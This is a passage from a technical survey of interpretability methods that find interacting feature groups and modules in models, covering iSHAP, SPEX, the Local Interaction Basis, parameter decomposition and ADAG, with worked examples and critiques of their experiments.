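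Among each method's most extreme scores, Archipelago's phrase attributions had a correlation of 0.84 with human sentiment ratings, compared with 0.79 for the next best method. The dataset supplied these phrases, so the result supports the attribution formula but not the detected groups.

### iSHAP: a test and a price for each merge

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) proposed iSHAP in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*. It uses a statistical test to decide which pairs interact and an explicit criterion to decide which merges are worthwhile.

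To find the edges, iSHAP samples rows from the data and gives each feature value a 50% chance of being replaced by that feature's value in the input being explained. It then runs the model on the altered rows and uses the same runs to test every pair of features. For each pair, the runs fall into four sets: both features replaced, only the first, only the second, or neither. If the features do not interact, the average outputs of the "both" and "neither" sets add up to the same total as those of the other two sets. iSHAP checks this with a Welch's t-test, which compares averages while allowing for unequal variances, and draws an edge if the difference is significant.

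The test averages over contexts, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose the output is the product of three features, each of which equals +1 at its real value and −1 otherwise. The bracket for any two of them is +4 or −4 depending on the third feature, so its average is zero and the test detects no edge. Archipelago squares the bracket before averaging, so it would detect all three edges. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss interactions that average to zero.

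Testing many pairs also produces false edges. With 200 features there are 19,900 pairs, so a significance level of 0.01 gives about 199 edges by chance, and each feature has about two of them on average. In a random graph of that density, about 80% of the nodes belong to one connected piece, so Archipelago's merging rule would be useless.

iSHAP therefore looks for the division $\Pi$ that minimises

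$$\Bigl(f(x) - \sum_{S \in \Pi} v(S)\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{S \in \Pi} \frac{|S|\,(|S|-1)}{2}$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected output when one knows only the features in group $S$, after shifting the model so that its average output is zero. The first term measures how far the groups' separate values are from adding up to the prediction. One group containing every feature would always fit perfectly, so the second term charges a price $\lambda$ for each pair of features in the same group.

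We apply this to the four-feature model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3x_4$ at the input $(1, 1, 2, 1)$, where the output is 4. The table uses marginal draws and $\lambda = 0.005$, the value Xu and colleagues used in their synthetic experiments.

| Groups | Sum of $v(S)$ | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four separate | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $\{x_3,x_4\}$, others separate | 4 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
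| $\{x_1,x_2\}$, $\{x_3,x_4\}$ | 4 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| One group of four | 4 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

iSHAP selects the correct division. If $x_3$ were 0.05 instead of 2, grouping it with $x_4$ would remove a squared error of only 0.0025, less than the penalty of 0.005, and iSHAP would leave the two separate. Its groups therefore show the interactions that matter for this prediction, not every interaction in the model. iSHAP also accepts conditional draws. At the original input, these make $\{x_1,x_2\}$, $\{x_3,x_4\}$ the best division, which restores the false group.

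The penalty limits chaining, because merging groups of $a$ and $b$ features increases it by $\lambda ab$. When the rest of the prediction already fits, a feature joins a group of five only if its joint effect with the group exceeds about 0.16. This threshold depends on the units of the output, so $\lambda$ has to be set for each model.

The criterion compares only totals, which is a weakness because errors can offset each other. In the model $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, with independent inputs that average zero, suppose the products are 1 and −1. The output and every single-feature value are then 0, so leaving all four features separate fits perfectly and iSHAP reports no groups. The interaction graph would still show both edges, so it is useful to read it alongside the groups.

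### Searching for the best division

Ten features can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways. Xu and colleagues use the graph to rule out most of them. They prove, under a mild assumption about $v$, that two features with no path between them never share a group in the best division. Two features connected by a path but not by a direct edge may still share a group, as $x_1$ and $x_3$ do in $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ when both products are large.

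The exact version of iSHAP scores every partition of the features that the graph allows. The greedy version starts with each feature in its own group, makes the merge that improves the criterion most, and repeats until no merge helps. It can stop too early. Suppose the model is $x_1x_2x_3$ and the inputs are independent with mean zero. The expected product is still zero after grouping any two features, so the first merge adds a penalty and no benefit. The greedy search therefore misses the group of three that the exact search finds.

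Finally, iSHAP treats the groups as the players and computes their Shapley values. In the four-feature example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ receive 1 each and $\{x_3,x_4\}$ receives 2. The first stage of the Owen value divides credit between groups in the same way.

### What the iSHAP experiments found

Xu and colleagues first tested iSHAP on random functions of 4 to 100 inputs with known groups, where each group contributed either the product of its inputs or the sine of their sum. iSHAP recovered the groups more accurately than NSHAP, which scores every subset of inputs and could handle only about ten inputs within ten minutes. The greedy search did nearly as well as the exact one. The inputs mostly had averages above zero, which avoids the failure described above. All the inputs were independent, so the experiment didn't test whether correlation creates false groups.

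Removing the interaction test showed how much the graph contributes. With the test, the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false groups) was 47% higher for the greedy search and 20% higher for the exact search, and run time was 53% and 95% lower, respectively. Without the test, even an exhaustive search of the criterion therefore picks up spurious groups that the test would have excluded.

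A second experiment used seven real datasets and five types of model. The researchers mixed the features of two rows into a new row and predicted the model's output for it by adding up attributions from the two original explanations. On credit data, iSHAP reached an $R^2$ of 0.9, while SHAP, NSHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one prediction) reached 0.6 to 0.7. But this measure favours large groups, because the procedure redrew any mixture that split one of iSHAP's groups. If one group contained every feature, only the two original rows would be allowed and the score would be a perfect 1.

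The case study explains a random forest's prediction that a 55-year-old Covid-19 patient would survive. SHAP attributes +28.1 percentage points to age, +7.1 to hypertension and −3.6 to diabetes, which makes hypertension look protective. iSHAP puts all three in one group and gives it +28.8 points, 18.6 of which it attributes to their interaction. Xu and colleagues explain that hypertension and diabetes lower the predicted odds of survival less at 55 than among the mostly older patients in the data. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the patient's age.

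The exact search can handle 32 features within an hour, and the greedy search a few hundred.

### Louvain on pairs of sentences

Some language tasks require comparing two texts, for example deciding whether evidence supports a claim. Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, used community detection to find which phrases a model connects across the two texts. The features are tokens (words or pieces of words).

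The edges are attention weights, which control how much information the model moves from one token to another. The researchers took the weights from one attention head in the top layer and kept only those between tokens of different texts. To choose the head, they divided the vector that feeds the classifier into one segment per head and picked the segment with the most influence on the answer. They measured influence either from the classifier's weights or by training a new classifier. This choice is questionable because models of this type mix the heads' outputs before they reach the classifier, so a segment does not correspond to a single head. Attention weights also show only that information can flow between two tokens, while an interaction value would show that the answer depends on them jointly.

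Louvain divides this graph into modules. Within each module, the method joins adjacent tokens into phrases and pairs every phrase from the first text with every phrase from the second. The score of a pair is the total edge weight between its tokens.

For comparison, three annotators marked related phrases in 7,071 examples from two datasets, one on logical inference and one on fact-checking. They labelled each relation as a synonym, an antonym or a more general term. They knew the correct answer, so they were explaining that answer rather than the model's behaviour.

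Ray Choudhury and colleagues first checked whether six fine-tuned models relied on the phrases that people had marked. In contradictory sentence pairs, removing short antonyms such as "man" and "woman" reduced the model's confidence far more per token than removing one marked phrase and one random phrase (0.215 versus 0.049). In pairs where one sentence implies the other, removing one marked and one random phrase had a larger effect than removing the marked synonyms. It also usually had a larger effect than removing the relevant relations for longer phrases in the fact-checking data.

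They then applied similar tests to Louvain's top three pairs. Given only those phrases, the models kept their original answers much more often than when given random ones. Removing those phrases instead reduced the models' confidence less than removing random ones did. The modules thus contained enough information for an answer but left out other text the models could use. The examples are also mixed. Louvain matched "One tan girl" with "a boy" and "ocean waves" with "beach", but also "feeling" with "is" and "while" with "watches". The researchers call this "modest success".

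*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) revisits the approach with three attribution methods on two small language models. It suggests that Louvain may limit how much of the relevant text the pairs cover, whichever method supplies the edges. This may be because modularity rewards dense groups of edges, whether or not those groups account for the model's answer. iSHAP's criterion at least compares each division with the output.

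### Communities first, Shapley values second

An earlier method grouped the features before computing attributions. Li, Dvornek and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Interpretation of Deep Learning Models Using Graph Structure*, studied networks that distinguish children with autism from other children by their brain scans. The features are 116 brain regions. The edges are correlations between the regions' activity, computed from the scans rather than the model, with below-average correlations removed. The researchers divided the regions into ten communities with a modularity algorithm, then computed Shapley values separately within each.

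The grouping was meant to save computation. The 116 regions have about $8 \times 10^{34}$ subsets. Ten communities of about 12 regions each would have about 41,000 in total, and the subsets of larger communities can be sampled.

The shortcut assumes that regions in different communities contribute independently, so it can't be used to test whether they do. Li and colleagues state that the values are exact if the communities' activity is independent, but independent activity isn't enough to make them exact. Suppose two independent switches are in different communities, and the model outputs 1 if exactly one of them is on. Knowing the state of only one switch doesn't help predict the output, so both switches get a score of zero, even though together they determine the output. In the four-feature model, a correlation graph would likewise separate $x_3$ from $x_4$ and group $x_1$ with $x_2$,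 although the model combines $x_3$ with $x_4$ and uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately.

In the test, the researchers altered the regions that accounted for half of the positive importance. The network's confidence fell by 0.69, compared with 0.34 when they scored each region on its own. A second version, which considered only each region's direct neighbours, produced a similar drop of 0.72. Considering regions jointly therefore helped, but dividing them into communities had no clear advantage. The test set contained only seven children with autism.

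### Interaction scores for long texts

Until 2025, the obstacle to applying these ideas to large language models was the number of combinations. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and more than eight trillion sets of five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, found a way to locate the strong interactions without trying every set. They mask parts of the text, record how the output $f$ changes, and describe the result by Fourier coefficients:

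$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S)$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over all sets of unmasked features, and $T$ is the set whose interaction we want to score. For a pair, the coefficient is one quarter of the bracket averaged over all contexts, which is essentially what iSHAP tests. Larger sets also have coefficients. In the earlier product of three features worth +1 or −1, every pair has a coefficient of zero and the triple has a coefficient of size 1, so SPEX can find an interaction that iSHAP's graph misses.

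SPEX relies on most coefficients being close to zero. It chooses masks that sum the coefficients into a few hundred bins, where most large coefficients are the only large one in their bin. Shifting the masks in a known way reverses a coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words the coefficient involves. The pattern of reversals identifies those words, and an error-correcting code from telecommunications lets SPEX read the pattern despite noise.

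SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for earlier methods that list every interaction. On long texts, it predicted the effect of randomly masking features up to 20% better than methods that score features singly. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the people. SPEX found a harmful interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

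They also used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. People had marked the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX recovered more of these than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are a flat list, which doesn't show which items must be combined. The scoring rule doesn't measure this either, since a single marked sentence counts as much as the correct set of three.

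SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs for random masks, then reads the coefficients from the trees, and about 200 coefficients are enough. Trees suit the task because strong interactions usually come with strong smaller ones among the same features. By the researchers' measure, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one feature from a strong interaction were also among the strongest. This figure is inflated because single features count as full successes. In their toy example, the score is 7/8 even though only half of the smaller sets within the one interaction are present. They report that the trees do worse when interactions lack this nested structure.

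Later work supports the general approach. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured interactions in language models and found that only a small fraction were large. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) reduces the computation by skipping the Fourier step and reading interaction values directly from the trees.

Measuring interactions is not always worth the extra runs. ProxySPEX can also treat a model's attention heads as features, and Butler and colleagues used it to choose which heads to remove with the least loss of accuracy. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) scored each head individually to find those that matter for arithmetic. Its method, with 300 runs over all 1,024 heads of a model, did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 runs over 96 of them, though those 500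 runs were a tenth of the number ProxySPEX's developers had used.

SPEX and ProxySPEX each return a list of feature sets that may overlap, rather than dividing the features into groups, so a word can belong to several interactions. This avoids chaining, because "not good" and "not bad" can remain separate sets. The list is harder to read than a few disjoint groups, and both papers list better post-processing as a remaining need. An analyst could run Leiden with the pair coefficients as edges, but this would again force each word into one module and would lose any interaction that exists only among three or more words.

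## The Local Interaction Basis: modules among internal features of small networks

A model's inputs are already divided into table columns or words, but inside a neural network an analyst has to choose the features before drawing a graph. Each layer produces a vector of activations, and any set of directions in that space can serve as the nodes. In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for directions that would make the graph sparse and modular. The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) is a set of directions for each layer, with one node for each direction.

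The choice of basis can create or destroy modules. Suppose one layer contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the next layer copies them as $c = a$ and $d = b$. The graph has two separate edges, so it has two modules. We can also rotate the first layer's axes by 45 degrees and describe it by $u = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $c = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $d = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, so the graph has four equally strong edges and no modules, although the network is the same.

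### Building the basis

LIB works backwards from the last layer and changes the axes twice in each layer. The first change uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds uncorrelated directions and ranks them by how much the activations vary along them. LIB subtracts the average activation, drops directions with almost no variation, and rescales the others to a variance of 1.

The second change looks at what the next layer does with these directions. For each input $x$, the Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table that records how fast each of the next layer's features changes as the activations move along each direction in this layer. LIB averages over the $n$ inputs to get

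$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x J(x)^{\top} J(x)$$

The new axes are the eigenvectors of $M$, which are also the singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked into one tall matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the next layer responds, on average, to a change along its axis. LIB drops axes that produce almost no response and multiplies each remaining axis by the square root of its eigenvalue. The last layer has no layer after it, so it gets only the PCA step, without rescaling.

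If a layer contains a direction $p$ with variance 1 and a direction $q$ with variance 100, PCA ranks $q$ first. But if the next layer computes $3p$ and ignores $q$, the eigenvalue for $q$ is zero and LIB drops it.

When the next layer is a linear function of this one, LIB removes all the cross-connections. After the first change the activations are uncorrelated with variance 1, so $JJ^{\top}$ is the covariance matrix of the next layer's features, which is diagonal because LIB has already made those features uncorrelated. Rotating to the singular vectors then makes $J$ diagonal too, so each feature affects exactly one feature in the next layer. In the copying example, this recovers the two modules whichever axes we start from, provided $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated and have different variances. LIB also splits any purely linear network into separate chains with one feature per layer, whatever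 the network's task.

The Jacobian of a nonlinear layer varies from input to input, but the Local Interaction Basis has to use the same axes for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues did not prove that their choice of axes gives the sparsest graph.

### Edges and edge ablation

The edges are influence edges between adjacent layers. On each input, integrated gradients gives an attribution $A_{ij}(x)$ for the effect of feature $j$ on feature $i$ in the next layer. The edge weight is the root mean square of these attributions:

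$$E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_x A_{ij}(x)^2}$$

As in Archipelago, squaring before averaging keeps opposite effects from cancelling. It also favours rare, strong effects. An attribution of 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere gives the same edge weight as an attribution of 1 on every input.

To find out which edges matter, the researchers remove them. Removing the edge from $j$ to $i$ means computing feature $i$ with feature $j$ set to zero, computing the other features in $i$'s layer normally, and running the rest of the network on the result. Because LIB has centred the activations, zero is feature $j$'s average value.

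They sort the edges by weight and search for the largest number they can remove, weakest first, while keeping the network's accuracy above a chosen level. The search takes 10 to 20 rounds. The weight of the weakest edge they must keep is the cutoff, $\varepsilon$. The procedure assumes that small edges are unimportant. If a small edge does matter, the search keeps it along with many larger edges that the network doesn't need.

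### Why the edge weights are logarithms

Before running Leiden, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced each weight $E_{ij}$ with $\log(E_{ij}/\varepsilon)$, for a reason given in a companion theory paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). A network is degenerate if its parameters can change without changing its outputs. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, predicts that training favours degenerate solutions because they occupy more of parameter space.

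Two such free changes can interfere with each other. If the loss (the error to be minimised) is $w_1^2w_2^2$ and both parameters are zero, changing either one alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. Free changes in two unconnected modules cannot interfere with each other, so a modular network should tend to have more freedom in total. The theory paper presents this as a heuristic argument that holds only if all else is equal. Real tasks may not have good modular solutions.

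Now suppose module A passes some values to module B. A free change inside A is certain not to disturb B only if it leaves all of those values unchanged, so each node that passes values between the modules adds a constraint. The number of these nodes is close to what graph theorists call node connectivity, the fewest nodes one must delete to separate two parts of a graph.

Connections also vary in strength. Let $\delta$ be the square root of the largest rise in loss that we are willing to ignore. If module B reads a value through a weight $w$, the value can drift by about $\delta/w$ before the loss rises by more than that. A stronger connection leaves less room, and the logarithm of the room falls by $\log(w/\delta)$. When several constraints are independent, their effects on the available volume multiply, so the logarithms add:

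$$\text{cost of the connection} \propto \sum_i \log\frac{w_i}{\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and logarithms to base 10, a connection of strength 1 has a weight of 2, and a connection of strength 0.1 has a weight of 1. Two connections of strength 0.1 therefore tie two modules as closely as one connection of strength 1, although their total strength is only a fifth as large. LIB replaces $\delta$ with the cutoff $\varepsilon$ from edge ablation. The weakest edge that has to stay gets a weight of zero, and an edge 1,000 times as strong as that gets only three times the weight of an edge 10 times as strong.

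Taking logarithms makes the total weight between two modules behave more like a count of edges, but the theory requires a count of nodes, which can give a different result. The table compares two ways of connecting a pair of modules, using edges of strength $100\varepsilon$ and base-10 logarithms.

| Connection from A to B | Nodes to cut | Log of each edge, then add | Add edges at each node, then take logs |
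|---|---|---|---|
| One feature with ten edges | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Two features with one edge each | 2 | 4 | 4 |

LIB takes the logarithm of each edge separately, which makes the first pair of modules look five times as entangled as the second. Adding up each node's edges before taking the logarithm, an option the theory paper mentions in a footnote, ranks the two pairs correctly. Bushnaq and colleagues call their version an approximation and a first proof of concept, which they chose because computing node connectivity takes a lot of computation.

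### Modular addition: groups with a known answer

The first test used a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Earlier researchers had found that such networks treat each number as an angle on a circle and add the angles, as one adds hours on a clock. The networks do this at several frequencies at once, where the frequency is the number of times the angle goes round the circle as the input runs from 0 to 112. Each frequency needs its own features, which should interact little with those of other frequencies, so a good method should return one module for each frequency.

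Bushnaq and colleagues trained five copies of the network from different random starting points. They chose the copy with the simplest graph and set the Leiden resolution parameter to 0.5 instead of the default 1. This copy relied mainly on frequencies 49, 38 and 36, and the Leiden modules mostly separated the frequencies. The researchers found less clear modules in the other four copies and concluded that the algorithm did not work reliably.

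The lower resolution setting tends to produce larger modules, so the default presumably split some frequencies across several modules. An analyst who did not know the frequencies would have had no reason to choose 0.5.

Many of the features used as nodes also mixed frequencies. Of the 150 features made up of the ten most important LIB features in each of three layers across the five copies, 74 had at least 90% of their variance at a single frequency. A feature that mixes two frequencies connects their modules, however well the algorithm divides the graph. Some mixing is expected in the last layer, where the network combines its frequencies into an answer. But PCA did about as well as LIB, with 68 features meeting the 90% threshold, and the difference came entirely from one copy.

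LIB discarded unused information better than PCA. Among the first 25 middle-layer features in each of the five copies, PCA had a total of 14 with incoming but no outgoing edges, and LIB had 3. LIB also needed fewer edges than PCA in all five copies across the attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, but in only three copies across the following step, which processes each position separately. A variant that aligns each layer with the network's output instead of the next layer gave nearly the same graph. In one copy, it needed 131 and 82 edges in the two steps, compared with 133 and 82 for LIB.

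### CIFAR-10: a strand that separates animals from vehicles

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Bushnaq and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, which classified about 47% of the test images correctly. Keeping 25 edges between each pair of layers preserved accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points. There are 3,600 possible edges between the two hidden layers, so 25 is less than 1% of them. LIB required fewer edges than PCA for every pair of layers in all five networks.

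One chain of thick edges, with a single feature in each layer, ran from the pixels to the output and separated animals from vehicles. Its last feature alone made this distinction with an AUROC of 0.932, close to the whole network's 0.946. PCA spread the same information over several directions.

The researchers then tested the feature by setting it, for each image, to its average value for the correct category, animal or vehicle. Accuracy over the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is very close to what we would expect if the intervention corrected the category for every image and left the choice within each category as accurate as before. The network already chose the right category for 88.2% of images, so it found the right class in about $47.6/88.2 = 54\%$ of those cases. Applying that rate to all images gives an expected overall accuracy of about 54%.

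This is good evidence that later layers use the feature to tell animals from vehicles. But the researchers found the chain by looking at the thickest edges, so the experiment supports the basis and the edge weights but does not test Leiden.

### GPT-2 small: a graph that stayed dense

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 blocks of layers and 768 dimensions in its main stream of activations. Using the Local Interaction Basis, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the edges between each pair of layers around an attention or processing step before the loss rose by 0.1. They call this a relatively large increase, since it lowers the typical probability of the correct next word by about 10%. With PCA, they could remove almost as many edges for the same increase in loss.

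Removing 95% of the edges still leaves a dense graph. Two layers of 768 features have about 590,000 possible edges between them, so keeping 5 to 20% would leave each feature with 38 to 154 edges. The researchers could not interpret most of this graph by inspection.

They could interpret the first four features, which encode a word's position in the text. One marks the first position, one rises steadily along the text, and two rise and fall in waves. Position explains about 97% of the variance in these features. The other features they examined were harder to understand. One feature's highest activations were mostly on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that pattern did not explain its moderate activations, so using only the top examples would have led to the wrong label.

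The position features also make grouping harder. The two strongest connect to most of the attention step's output features, since attention often depends on position. Each can be cut as a single node, but the edge-based score counts all of its edges, as in the first row of the table above.

The researchers had already changed the graph to deal with a similar hub. GPT-2 repeatedly divides its activations by their overall spread, which makes every output depend on every input. The researchers gave this spread its own node so that the dense connections would pass through it.

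The paper found no evidence of modularity in language models. It reports edge counts for them but no modules or modularity scores, so this finding is mainly a judgement that the graphs were dense and hard to read. Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis*, an online summary of the two papers, describes the outcome as "mostly a negative result". On TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on children's stories, LIB consistently gave a sparser graph than PCA across the attention and processing steps. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that even a similar gain in sparsity on GPT-2 small would not make a detailed search for modules practical.

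### Did the basis, the edges or the partition fail?

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the problem is the basis. LIB allows at most as many features as a layer has dimensions, but networks may represent more by letting feature directions overlap (superposition). Suppose a plane contains three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, and each drives its own output. The true graph has three separate strands, but any basis for the plane gives only two nodes. If one axis lies along the first feature, that axis connects to all three outputs and the other axis connects to two. No partition of this graph can recover the three strands, because each needs its own starting node and there are only two.

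Apollo Research had deliberately left out superposition to start from the simplest theory and to try something different from other groups. The paper also reports that the features of sparse autoencoders, which allow superposition, were easier to interpret than LIB's.

Superposition alone does not explain the partition's failures, because the partition was already unreliable on modular addition. To test whether the features are at fault, one could build the modular addition graph from pure Fourier waves and run Leiden on it. If the modules still didn't match the frequencies, the fault would lie in the edges or the partition.

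Another weakness of standard modularity is that dividing a layered graph by depth can raise the score even when the graph has no separate circuits. Suppose a graph has ten layers, and every feature connects equally to every feature in the next layer. Dividing it into blocks of three, four and three layers gives a $Q$ of 0.43, because the null model includes edges between distant layers, which this graph cannot have. A modularity score for a deep network therefore needs a null model that preserves the layer structure.

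The edges may also have made the graph look denser than the computation on any one input. LIB averages over the whole dataset, and edge ablation removes the same edges for every input. If each input used a random 1% of the edges, 300 inputs would together use about 95% of them, so a graph of the whole dataset would be dense.

Adding features would not necessarily improve the modules. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a later post from Apollo Research, gives the example of a layer that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. A sparse autoencoder tends to learn four features, one for each combination, because only one is then active at a time. But later layers may use colour and shape separately. Each of the four features then connects to both colour and shape, so the graph has eight edges and forms one piece. Separate features for blue, red, square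 and circle would have four edges and form two modules.

The post concludes that a decomposition of activations has to use information about what the model computes from them. One commenter replied that the attributions of "red square" and "red circle" should add up to that of "red", so nothing is lost. That may be true of the total, but community detection runs on the separate attributions, before they are added up. Bushnaq later argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the features a model uses need not form a basis or dictionary for its activations.

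### From activations to parameters

The group's next approach divided up the network's parameters instead. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and learns a set of components with three properties:

- they add up to the original weights
- only a few of them are needed for any one input
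- each is simple, meaning that it involves few directions in few layers.

For each input, the method uses gradient attributions to estimate each component's importance. It then runs the network with only the sum of the highest-ranked components as its weights, and adjusts those components to reproduce the original output. A component can span several layers, so it is already a group of weights that act together. Training finds these groups directly, without building a graph or partitioning it.

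This approach also avoids the limit on the number of features. In a toy network that compresses its inputs into fewer dimensions than it has inputs, the method found one component for each input. In a network that computed more functions than it had neurons, it recovered the separate functions, including functions spread over two or more layers. These were all small networks with known answers, and each component needed as much memory as the whole network.

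Stochastic parameter decomposition, a successor that takes less compute, splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that it also replaces the fixed number of active components with a learned estimate of which pieces each input needs. Splitting each matrix separately brings back the grouping problem, because a mechanism may need pieces from several matrices.

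Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. During training, their version, VPD, searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal most damages the output, and adjusts the pieces so that removing that combination preserves the output. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by looking only for the mechanisms that process a chosen subset of data.

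The protection against removal is incomplete. The divergence between the original and altered predictions, where 0 means no change, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of removals and 40.2 after 320 steps. A piece that looks unnecessary for an input can therefore still affect the output when certain other pieces are also removed.

### Clustering the pieces

To group pieces from different matrices, the 2026 paper uses description length instead of Leiden. Each group counts as active at a position in the text if any of its pieces is needed there. The algorithm looks for the grouping that minimises

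$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\bigl(\log_2 k + \alpha r_i\bigr)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of positions at which group $i$ is active, and $r_i$ is the number of pieces in it. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to name one group out of $k$. The second term charges for the size of every active group, and $\alpha$ sets the price. The algorithm starts with each piece alone and merges pairs, usually choosing among the few cheapest merges at random so that one early mistake does not decide the result.

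The setting $\alpha$ has much the same effect as a resolution parameter. Suppose two pieces are needed equally often, and let $c$ be the probability that one is needed at a position where the other is. Merging them lowers the cost if

$$\alpha < \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

With 10,000 groups, an $\alpha$ of 1 merges pieces once $c$ exceeds about 0.13, while an $\alpha$ of 10 requires about 0.60.

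The rule does not correct for chance. Two unrelated pieces that are each needed at 70% of positions have a $c$ of 0.7, so they would merge even at the stricter setting. Some pieces are needed almost everywhere, including a pair that helps the model attend to the previous word. Grouping such pieces shortens the description but is not evidence that they work together.

The algorithm can also miss pieces that work together, because it compares them only at the same position. An attention mechanism may depend on one piece at the current word and another at the earlier word it looks up. If these two are never active at the same position, the algorithm has no basis for grouping them, but an influence graph could connect them.

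Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully and seldom used the clusters, because most pieces were interpretable on their own. Instead, they traced circuits by hand through attribution graphs of individual pieces, for tasks such as closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her".

Clustering also barely improved reproducibility. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each item to its closest counterpart, the average similarity was 0.28 for single pieces and 0.32 for clustered components, where 1 means identical. They are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

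## ADAG: grouping the neurons behind an answer of Llama 3.1 8B

Bushnaq and colleagues could trace circuits in their four-layer model without groups because most of its pieces could be understood individually. This is rarely possible in larger language models. An attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, routinely has 600 to 5,000 features for one short prompt (Birardi and Paulo, 2026, *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*).

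Researchers read such a graph by merging its features into supernodes. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one supernode may represent Dallas, another may represent Texas, and a third may promote the names of capitals. Sorting the features by hand can take one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. Tools such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) let users draw groups and run interventions on them, but users still decide which features belong together.

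ADAG, which Arora and colleagues released in April 2026, automates this decision. They applied it mainly to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. ADAG uses individual neurons as features.

### The neuron graph

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons in the layers that process each position in the text separately. ADAG uses these neurons directly instead of training an SAE. An earlier paper from the same group, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found that circuits of neurons can match circuits of SAE features in sparsity and performance.

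To score the neurons, ADAG replaces the network with a linear approximation that gives the same output on the prompt. Each nonlinear step becomes a multiplication by a constant, the attention pattern stays fixed, and wherever the network multiplies two activations, each gets half the credit. The attribution of a neuron is then

$$\alpha = a\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation at one position in the text and $T$ is the sum of the model's scores for the five most likely next words. ADAG keeps the neurons whose attribution exceeds 0.5% of $T$. Edge weights follow the same formula, with the activation of a later neuron in place of $T$.

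### What a neuron reads and what it writes

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words that its output directly promotes. Arora and colleagues found that both methods can miss much of what a neuron does. For 128 random neurons from each layer, they measured which words had caused the strongest activations. The eight preceding tokens explained these activations well only in the first three layers. Effects on the output can also be distant, since more than half of the time the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next word was at an earlier position in the text.

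ADAG therefore describes each neuron by two attribution profiles, which cover the whole prompt:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}, \qquad W_j = a\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial a}$$

Here $x_i$ is the numerical form in which the model receives the $i$-th word of the prompt, and $y_j$ is the model's score for the $j$-th candidate answer. The profile $R$ measures how much of the neuron's activation came from each word, and $W$ measures how much the neuron raises or lowers each answer's score. For example, a neuron might get most of its activation from "Dallas", raise the score for "Austin" and lower the score for "Oklahoma".

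For every prompt on which two neurons both passed the threshold, ADAG computes the cosine between their $R$ profiles and the cosine between their $W$ profiles. It sets negative values to zero, then takes the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2rw}{r+w}$$

where $r$ and $w$ are the two cosines. If two neurons read the prompt in nearly the same way ($r = 0.9$) but have little in common in what they promote ($w = 0.1$), the ordinary mean is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is only 0.18. If one neuron promotes the answers that the other suppresses, $w$ is zero and so is $s$. The final similarity of two neurons is the average of $s$ over the prompts they share.

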